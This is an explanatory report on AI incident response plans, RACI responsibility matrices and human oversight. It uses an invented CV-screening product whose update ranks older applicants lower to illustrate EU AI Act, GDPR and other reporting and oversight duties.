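# Incident response, role assignment and human oversight for deployed AI products

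## Incident plans, responsibility matrices and human oversight explained

An AI incident occurs when an AI system's behaviour or failure causes harm or creates more risk than the organisation running it has accepted. Companies that sell or use AI products prepare for incidents in three ways. They write a response plan for detecting an incident, judging its severity, limiting the damage, repairing the product and learning from what happened. They record who does each task and who makes each decision, usually in a table called a RACI matrix. They also arrange human oversight, in which people who can understand, override and stop the product supervise it while it runs.

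Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly over whether harm must already have happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions, including the one in the EU AI Act (the European Union's main law on AI), require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near misses. The Act defines only a "serious incident", which a company must report to an authority: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company planning ahead needs a wider definition, such as the one in the *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) from Japan's AI Safety Institute. It uses the term for behaviour that exceeds the risk tolerance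 of society or of the organisation, even if it has not yet caused harm.

### The companies involved, and an invented example

Responsibility for an AI product usually runs across several companies. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. Many providers don't train a model themselves but build on a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can integrate into their products. The EU AI Act also calls the maker of such a model a provider. To avoid confusion, "model supplier" here means the company whose general-purpose model is built into someone else's product.

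In this invented example, a provider sells employers a CV-screening product built on a model supplier's general-purpose model. One deployer, a large employer, receives 1,000 applications a day, which the product scores and ranks. Recruiters read the top 100 and choose whom to interview, and the other 900 applicants get a rejection by e-mail. One Monday the provider ships an update that moves the product to the supplier's newer model and rewrites part of the prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every CV. From then on, the product ranks applicants over 50 lower than equally qualified younger ones. No error message appears, and the product runs as fast as before. If one applicant in five is over 50, the fault affects 200 people a day, or 1,000 in a five-day week.

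The AI Act treats employment as one of its high-risk areas. The duties for this area start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

### What goes wrong when one piece is missing

Suppose the provider has a good plan, but nobody is authorized to trigger it. On Thursday a support engineer reads a complaint that the shortlisted applicants seem oddly young. The plan covers rollback, which means returning the product to an earlier version known to work. The engineer thinks that is the head of product's decision, the head of product wants a legal opinion, and the lawyers ask whether this is an incident. Meanwhile, the product ranks another 200 older applicants each day.

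*Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?*, from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, reports that when an attack on a chatbot involves several companies, the response often stalls because no one has clear authority over detection, containment and repair. The group's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) also includes clarifying who may disable a system or roll it back among its lessons. One way to avoid such delays is to separate reporting an incident from deciding to activate the response plan. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, written for state agencies, requires all staff to report suspected incidents immediately and makes one role, the AI system owner, responsible for activating the plan.

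A named owner is little use without the right information, though. The employer might make its head of recruitment the owner of the CV product and give her a dashboard showing the number of CVs processed and the hours saved. Both figures look fine all week, but nobody breaks the rankings down by age, and the provider never told her about the update. The AI Safety Institute classifies organisations by whether they can observe a system's behaviour and whether they can control it. It warns that those that have control but can't see the cause of a problem tend to overreact, for example by shutting down far more than they need to. The head of recruitment could just as easily do nothing, because her dashboard doesn't show a problem.

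A recruiter may have enough information to spot a problem but lack the control to fix it. For example, she may notice that almost nobody over 50 reaches the top 100, but her screen only lets her accept or decline single candidates, and she cannot switch the ranking off. The institute calls this position "limited control". She can only write to the provider, which may not help. In one of the institute's hypothetical scenarios, an AI agent ships goods from a warehouse at night without authorisation. The developer replies that the model is normal, the provider calls the command unexpected, and the user never learns the cause.

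### How AI incidents differ from outages and security breaches

Software outages are usually easy to notice because pages stop loading, error counts climb and an automatic monitor alerts an engineer. The CV product passes these checks after the update because it still returns a ranked list on time.

Real services also return bad results without reporting an error. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024 and found this failure in 14.5% of the severe generative AI incidents that they read closely. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in the company's other cloud services. The monitors on the AI services also raised more false alarms (11.0% against 3.8%). Immaturity may explain some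 of the gap, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The figures also come from one company and are nearly three years old.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can give a different output on the next run. A single bad output is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and a tester who repeats the input may see nothing wrong. In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs lowered the quality of answers from Anthropic's model Claude. With one of them, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and it opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly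 because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The CV product would be just as hard to judge from single cases. One 54-year-old ranked 300th proves little, and someone would have to compare hundreds of rankings to see the pattern.

Meanwhile, the harm builds up. Each older applicant sees only one rejection, which is nothing unusual. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation sees every sign of harm, and that when the effects are thinly spread, the provider and the deployer may be unable to detect them at all, leaving only reports from the people affected. Rejected applicants are badly placed to make such reports because they have no one to compare themselves with. Whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many is also still an open question, so the provider could log the CV fault as a single event or as 1,000 a week.

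A product can also get worse without being updated, which is usually called drift. *AI incident response plans*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the example of a model trained on data from before the Covid-19 pandemic, whose predictions no longer match current conditions.

Once someone suspects the update, finding the cause still takes time. It could be the supplier's new model, the provider's new prompt or a combination of the two. Chen and colleagues found that one symptom, such as a strange output, can come from faulty hardware, wrong settings, a code defect or misuse. Engineers took about 70% longer on average to bring a generative AI incident under control than other incidents (1.12 units of time compared with 0.65; Microsoft does not disclose the length of a unit).

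The closest real parallel to the invented update is in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026. Between 4 March and 16 April, the company made three changes to its coding product. Each affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the complaints. One change was a prompt instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop in performance, and they removed the instruction four days after its release.

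Containment is any step that stops harm from spreading before anyone has fixed the cause. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a slide deck from the US investment firm In-Q-Tel, Brennen (2026) warns that finding the cause can take weeks and recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan for that period before release.

Security breaches also differ from AI incidents in that they have an attacker. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes ordinary security reporting as covering cases where a malicious actor exploits a weakness and the system's operator is the victim. AI safety is concerned with protecting outsiders from the system. In the CV update case, the victims are job applicants and the cause is a change the provider made deliberately and in good faith, so there is no intruder to lock out.

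How often an attacker plays a part depends on what one counts. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify the reports in the AI Incident Database, lists about half of them as intentional. Much of that half appears to be fraud, scams and deepfakes, where somebody uses an AI tool against a third person. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates such misuse from attacks on AI systems themselves. The newer MIT figure therefore does not show that half of all incidents begin with someone breaking into a product. A response plan still has to cover attacks, but a plan that covers only attacks would not cover the CV fault.

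### The four RACI letters

RACI stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) gives the usual meanings. The responsible person does the work, and several people can share it. The accountable person answers for the action or decision, and there can be only one. Consulted people give their views before the decision, in a two-way exchange. Informed people hear about it afterwards and need not reply.

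Each activity should have only one accountable person. If two managers are both accountable for switching off the CV product, each can reasonably wait for the other. Different people can be accountable for different activities, as three rows from the Coalition for Secure AI's sample matrix show. The incident commander in the matrix is the one person who directs the response while an incident is open.

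| Activity | Incident commander | AI/ML engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical investigation | Consulted | Accountable and responsible | Informed | Informed |
| Take model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| External communications | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |

All four columns are roles inside one company. A matrix for the CV product would also need columns for the employer and the model supplier to show who tells whom about the update.

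Kacianka and Pretschner note that tools like RACI do not rest on a developed research literature, and they include it because organisations use it in practice. RACI is useful because it helps align what a person thinks their job is, what colleagues think it is and what the person actually does. These diverge again over time, so a matrix that nobody revisits becomes outdated.

### In the loop and on the loop

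People often use "human in the loop" to describe very different kinds of oversight. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose distinguishing them by whether the system would produce its decision if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop. If it would, but the person can prevent or change the decision, the person is on the loop. For example, a system that acts only after someone approves has a human in the loop, while one that allows thirty seconds for a veto and then acts has a human on the loop, even if the two screens look similar.

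A single product can have a human in the loop for some decisions and not for others. The employer's recruiters are in the loop for interviews, because nobody gets one until a recruiter picks them, but no one is in the loop for the 900 rejections a day. The employer could truthfully state that a human chooses every interviewee, even though the recruiters would never see the people whom the faulty update had pushed down the list.

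The employer could put someone on the loop to oversee the rejections. Suppose the e-mails go out at midnight unless she stops them, and she checks the day's ranking by age group each evening. She can then catch the fault before it affects anyone. If she checks only once a week, she can still correct the product for the future, but up to 1,000 older applicants will already have received rejections.

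For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone the organisation has systematically prepared, and who can monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A person can hold either position without meeting that definition. For example, someone who must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. This is likely when automation bias sets in, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. Baum and Laux also see a problem in giving both jobs to one person, because someone who has to keep a process moving may lose the distance needed to question it. When one person has to do both because no one else is available, they suggest that a second, independent person review the overall patterns.

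### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Eight kinds of evidence can help show whether incident plans, responsibility matrices and human oversight work. Legal texts establish what a company must do, but not whether doing it prevents harm. Published guidance records what practitioners recommend, often without a test of the advice. Interviews can reveal how people inside companies understand their roles and why they skip steps, but a few dozen volunteers can't show how common a practice is. Incident reports prove that a failure can happen and often show how it unfolded. They are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because reporting is mostly voluntary and the sample is biased, as MIT warns about its own data. A company's account of its own failure, such as Anthropic's, has detail that no outsider could reconstruct, but the company chose what to publish. Surveys measure the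 share of firms that claim to have a plan, which is quite different from the share whose plan would work in a real incident. Controlled experiments are the best way to find out whether a particular change, such as a different screen layout, helps people catch more errors, but the participants are often volunteers doing short tasks with little at stake. Observing products in use captures the real stakes and the real boredom, but usually can't separate one cause from another. Audits can test both whether a control would work if people followed it (design effectiveness) and whether they did follow it and it worked (operating effectiveness), but only for the period and records the auditor examined.

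## Legal duties on human oversight, roles and monitoring

The EU AI Act divides human oversight between the provider, which has to build a product that people can supervise, and the deployer, which has to supply the people. The Act covers the CV product, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. The Act's duties are binding, but most of those on oversight have not started yet because legislators postponed them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus did not change the wording of the articles on logs, oversight and deployers, and it made small changes to those on quality management and monitoring.

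### When the duties start

| Provision | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | 2 February 2025; softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 17 (logs, oversight, quality management) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
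| AI Act, Article 26 (staffing and use) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |
| AI Act, Article 72 (post-market monitoring) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but with little effect before the two later dates |
| GDPR, Article 22 (solely automated decisions) | Organisations that make such decisions about people | 25 May 2018 |

Formally, the post-market monitoring duty in Article 72 already applies. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe notes that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that the Act's general start date did not move. However, the postponed Section 1 contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is hard to see which hiring products Article 72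 could cover before December 2027.

The Act's high-risk duties will apply to products on the market before the start date only if the provider significantly changes their design after that date. A single earlier sale is enough to qualify for this exemption, so if the provider sold the CV product to one employer in 2026, it could still sell the same design to others in 2028 without meeting these duties. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

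An update like the one in the example could end this exemption. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the product against the Act, and that affects compliance or alters the product's purpose. A new model and a rewritten prompt that push older applicants down the list seem likely to qualify. The definition is awkward to apply to products from before the start date, because they may never have had such an assessment. A provider that changes models every few months would be unwise to count on the exemption.

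Some duties already apply. Article 4 requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The employer must therefore take some steps to help its recruiters understand the CV product, but one recruiter's confusion does not prove a breach. The Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces also applies, and so do the model supplier's duties as the maker of a general-purpose model. EU equality law has long prohibited age discrimination in hiring, so the faulty rankings could be unlawful now, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

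### The five abilities in Article 14

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

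Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The head of recruitment's dashboard would not be enough for this, because it shows neither the rankings by age group nor the change of model.

The people overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 14 specifically mentions systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, which include the CV product. Because the wording requires only awareness, a provider might try to comply with a line of warning text above the ranking. Experiments can test whether such warnings change what recruiters do.

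Human overseers must be able to interpret the product's output correctly. Suppose it gives an applicant a score of 71. This might mean that the CV meets 71% of the job's requirements, or that it beats 71% of the day's other applications. A recruiter who doesn't know which meaning applies can't tell whether a low score for an experienced candidate is odd.

The people who oversee the system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiters in the example can reject someone in the top 100, but they cannot reinstate the applicant ranked 300th unless the screen lets them open the other 900 CVs. Reversing a result is even harder once the rejection e-mail has gone out, because somebody must then write to the applicant and reopen the application.

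Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system or interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Whether stopping the ranking is safe depends on the design of the rest of the product. If the e-mail program rejects every applicant whom no recruiter has picked by midnight, switching off the ranking at noon could lead to the rejection of all 1,000 applicants. To halt safely, this product would also have to hold the e-mails and leave the recruiters with an unranked list.

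Under Article 14, the provider can build an oversight measure into the product, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the provider must identify the measure before the product goes on sale. A provider that builds no age breakdown and leaves each employer to invent its own checks has not met this duty.

The article requires a person to approve each output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), similarly accepts that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. It advises that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more checks and governance the system needs.

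### What else the provider must build and document

Article 12 covers logs, the records that a system makes automatically as it runs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record the events needed to spot risks and substantial modifications, to support the provider's post-market monitoring, and to let the deployer monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the CV provider has to decide what its own logs should contain. To trace the fault, its engineers would need at least the model version, the prompt version, and each applicant's score and rank. Without the version numbers, they could not easily tell that Monday's rankings came from a different model.

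*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In the CV case, a log could show that a recruiter opened 100 CVs but not whether she knew she could open the rest. The paper argues for wider logging, but regulators have not adopted this argument as a reading of Article 12.

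Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions that keep the product in line with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists thirteen aspects the system must cover, including managing modifications, testing, record-keeping, post-market monitoring, reporting serious incidents under Article 73, and communicating with customers and authorities. The thirteenth is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for all the aspects listed.

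A provider could write this framework as a RACI matrix, though the Act does not prescribe a format. For the CV product, the matrix would have to show who approves a change of model, who tests the new version for effects on older applicants, and who tells employers about the change. The duty covers only the provider's own managers and staff, so a provider could meet it in full without any agreement on who at the employer can switch the ranking off.

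Small companies can do less paperwork. Under the amended article, the effort required is proportionate to the provider's size, as long as the product stays just as compliant. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies meet some elements in a simplified way. In a five-person start-up, one person could reasonably appear in most rows of the matrix. The European standard EN 18286 covers quality management under the Act in detail.

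The provider also depends on its model supplier for information, technical access and other help it needs to comply, and Article 25 requires the two companies to set these out in a written agreement. The European Union added this duty to those whose breach can lead to fines. The Act does not say what the agreement must contain in a case like this one, but a useful one would include advance notice of model changes, access for testing, and a period in which the old model stays available for rollback. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not, even if the model is free. A provider that downloads an open model may therefore struggle to find anyone to sign the agreement.

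Article 72 covers monitoring after a product is sold. The European Commission's *Article 72* page describes a duty to collect, document and analyse data on the product's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can judge whether the product still complies. Waiting for complaints would not meet this standard. The provider must also write a monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced the Commission's power to impose a standard format for the plan with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. That date is three months before the main deadline for providers of hiring products.

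The CV provider cannot monitor well on its own because it has the scores but doesn't know whom the employer interviewed and hired. Under Article 72, deployers may provide data, but the article does not require them to, and under Article 26 they must inform the provider only "where relevant". A provider that wants monthly outcome figures by age group should require them in the sales contract.

Privacy law limits some of these checks. To test whether the product disadvantages applicants by ethnicity or disability, a company has to process personal data that is specially protected under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. The amended Act allows providers of high-risk systems to do this when other data is inadequate, under conditions such as strict access controls and deletion afterwards. It now gives deployers a similar permission but does not require them to run such checks. Age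 is not one of the specially protected types, so the check that would have exposed Monday's fault needs only an ordinary legal basis.

### What the deployer must staff

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers remain free to organise their own resources when carrying out the measures the provider has specified. The employer can therefore assign oversight to a recruiter, a manager or a separate team, as long as they have the required competence, training, authority and support.

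In the example, competence would mean that the overseer knows enough about hiring and simple statistics to see that a shortlist with almost nobody over 50 is suspicious. Training would cover this product's limits. Authority would let her hold the midnight e-mails without first asking the head of recruitment. Support would mostly mean giving her enough time. Reviewing all 900 rejected CVs at 30 seconds each would take her seven and a half hours a day, so the employer would have to hire more people or, more realistically, have her check patterns across groups and read a sample.

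Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If a deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use of the system. In the invented Thursday example, the employer must therefore stop using the ranking once it has good reason to suspect age discrimination, without waiting for the provider to finish its investigation, so someone on its staff needs the power to suspend the system.

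The employer must keep the product logs under its control for at least six months. If the product runs on the provider's servers, the employer may hold very few of the logs, so it should check before buying that it can get the rest. The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Before using such a system on its own workers, it must inform them and their representatives. A rejected applicant who has received a notice knows that she can ask about the ranking, although the notice does not show that the ranking was unfair.

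Many employers may not realise that these duties are theirs. Writing for the IAPP before the Omnibus, a practitioner who prepares deployers for the Act lists "That is the vendor's job" as a recurring misconception. This is one adviser's experience with clients, so it does not show how common the mistake is.

### GDPR Article 22 and reviewers who cannot change anything

The GDPR already applies to the CV product, and the amended AI Act leaves it in force. Article 22, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A recital gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent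 exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill that would reword Article 22.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to supervise a high-risk system, even if a person makes every final decision. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on whether a person took part in a particular decision. The CV product's 900 daily rejections, made without human involvement, are very probably solely automated decisions, so the employer would need one of the Article 22 exceptions to justify them.

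Suppose the employer tries to solve this by adding a clerk who clicks "approve" on the batch of rejections each evening but cannot open the CVs or hold back an e-mail. His approval makes no difference under the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities say in guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines are not law, but the same authorities enforce the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings are binding, took a similar view in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. It held that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 when a lender draws strongly on it to decide on a loan. Having a person make the final decision is therefore not enough if that person just follows the score.

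The clerk's click adds a human step, but he cannot change which 900 people receive the e-mail, so the arrangement also fails under the AI Act. If the software does not let him overturn a rejection, the provider has not given overseers the ability to override that Article 14 calls for. If it does but the employer forbids him to use that function, the employer has not given him the authority that Article 26 requires.

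Good oversight under the AI Act does not automatically satisfy the GDPR. An overseer who checks a hiring system's rankings by age group each evening may provide the oversight that Article 14 requires. But if she lets 900 rejections through on a normal night without considering any individual applicant, each one is arguably still a solely automated decision under the GDPR. The employer would also need a recruiter who can properly reconsider a rejection when an applicant asks.

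### The draft European standards

Articles 12 and 14 are short, and European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in the detail. Following these standards is voluntary. However, once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, products that follow it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, according to the page for *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The drafts on logging and human oversight do not yet carry this presumption.

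The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, goes further than Article 14, as shown by its table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute. The draft sorts oversight measures into reviews after the fact, interventions triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on how quickly a person must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible, and overload. It also covers testing for automation bias, where Article 14 mentions only awareness, and sets separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output and for moving to a safe state. For measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, it sets conditions and limits on the remaining risk. *AI trustworthiness framework* from BSI, the British standards body, describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems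 on the market, so an employer would find less in it about running a team of overseers.

The draft came out in Germany on 7 August 2026, and the public comment period closed on 7 October. DIN lists it as a draft and gives no outcome for the consultation. Companies can use it to plan, but the requirements may still change.

The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. It defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not happen. It also explains that traceability under Article 12 means the logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct how the system was working and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An update would be an obvious reason to make these checks.

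The draft also links how long a company keeps its logs to the harm that could occur. Where the harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute it. The CV product could cause such harm, because an applicant cannot get back a job that has gone to someone else. The company might have to keep that product's logs for much longer than the Act's six-month minimum, because a pattern of age discrimination could take a year or more to emerge.

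There is also an international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), on which comments closed in February 2026. Companies can choose whether to follow it.

### Outside the EU

The best-known American text is voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and no company has to follow it unless a contract or another law says so. It lists outcomes for an organisation to aim at and leaves the methods open. Several of them deal with roles and oversight:

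- GOVERN 2.1 asks for documented roles, responsibilities and lines of communication that are clear to staff.
- GOVERN 3.2 asks for policies that define and distinguish people's roles in working with AI systems and in overseeing them.
- MAP 3.5 asks organisations to define, assess and document their oversight processes.
- MANAGE 2.4 asks for mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who know that this is their responsibility.
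- MANAGE 4.1 asks for monitoring after deployment, including ways to capture feedback from users and to handle appeals, incidents and changes.

MANAGE 2.4 most closely addresses the provider's problem on Thursday, when it could roll back the update but no one there knew the decision was theirs. The framework separates provider from deployer less strictly than the AI Act does, so the companies would still have to agree which of them covers each outcome.

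South Korea's AI Basic Act has been legally binding since 22 January 2026. It requires providers of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring, to arrange human management and supervision, plan for risks and user protection, and keep records of what they did. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. The CV provider would therefore have an oversight duty in South Korea well before its Article 14 duty starts in the EU.

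California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making are binding too. They took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The clerk who approves rejections in bulk meets none of these conditions, so his approval would not exempt the employer from the rules.

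The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new provisions have applied since February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". UK law now permits such decisions more widely than the GDPR does, but limits them more tightly when they rely on specially protected data. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British employer could therefore justify the 900 automatic rejections more easily, but it would still need someone who can reverse a rejection.

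## Legal duties to report incidents

A company whose AI product causes serious harm may have to tell an authority within days. Article 73 of the EU AI Act places this duty on providers of high-risk AI systems. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has placed a separate duty on suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of hiring products will not have to report under Article 73 before 2 December 2027.

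Much of the detail on Article 73 comes from the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) dates the draft to 26 September and the end of the comment period to 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published one. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank that takes account of the Omnibus, still lists the guidance as a draft. Several lists in the draft contain blanks, so changes are likely.

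### What makes an incident serious

Under the Act, an incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm.

| Harm in the Act | Meaning in the draft guidance |
|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | Includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, impairment of the body and serious psychological disease |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Includes damage that requires rebuilding, and permanent loss of essential records |
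| Breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Only breaches that significantly interfere with these rights on a large scale |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Includes property too damaged for its intended use, and contamination of natural resources |

The CV product's fault would come under fundamental rights. The Commission's draft limits this category to large-scale breaches, to keep authorities from receiving reports that need no action. The Act itself has no such limit, and a court could read it more broadly. One of the draft's examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. Age is not in the example, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on all three grounds. EU law allows some differences in treatment based on age if the employer can justify them, but an accidental ranking fault would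 be hard to justify. With 200 older applicants affected each day, the provider should assume that the fault is reportable.

The draft's reading of indirect causation largely rules out an objection by the provider that the employer, not the product, rejected these people. A fault counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. For example, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading, and the patient gets the wrong treatment. In another example, very close to the CV case, a system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who pass this first check.

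The draft covers harm from using a system as intended or misusing it in a reasonably foreseeable way, but not harm from unexpected errors by users. The employer in the example reads the top 100 and rejects the rest, as the provider expects customers to do.

### When the time limits start

A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its product and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also sets outer limits, which run from the moment when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident:

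- The general limit is 15 days.
- If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.
- For a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement", the limit is two days.

The 15 days are therefore not a period of grace. A provider that confirms the link on the third day has to report then.

Neither the Act nor the draft defines "aware". Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. By that standard, Thursday's complaint to the CV provider's support engineer would not be enough, but a comparison of the rankings by age group would be. It is also unclear when the deployer's knowledge starts the reporting period. The safest approach is to count from the first credible sign at either company and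 write down the time.

The two-day limit for widespread infringements could apply to the CV provider. A widespread infringement is, roughly, an unlawful act that harms the shared interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the company is based. One company's unlawful practice in at least three member states at once can also qualify. An update usually reaches every customer on the same day, so a provider with customers across Europe could meet either description. The draft's examples of shared interests are environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions. It is debatable whether equal treatment in hiring also counts, but a provider that waits for an answer may miss the deadline.

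To meet the deadlines, a provider can send an incomplete report first and a full one later. The report goes to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where it occurred, under the draft the report goes to the authority where the deployer has its place of business.

### Investigating without losing the evidence

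After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authority, which under the draft means replying within 24 hours. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. If fundamental rights are at stake, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect them, such as equality bodies.

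During its investigation, the provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten data and edited log files among the possible alterations. A rollback could well count as one, since it changes both the model and the prompt.

The CV provider does not have to leave the faulty version running. The employer can stop using the ranking at once without changing the product. The provider can save a copy of the faulty prompt, the settings and the logs, note the exact model version, send the authority a short message and then roll back. With preparation, this could take an afternoon. The model itself may be the hardest item to preserve, because it runs on the supplier's servers and the supplier may retire it.

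### What the deployer must report

Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The draft considers a provider unreachable if it has not answered within 24 hours.

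An employer could therefore have to file a full report on a product it did not build. It would know which applicants it had rejected, but probably not that the provider had changed the model on Monday. The employer would be much less likely to have this duty if the provider had an emergency contact staffed at weekends.

### Whether Article 73 applies yet

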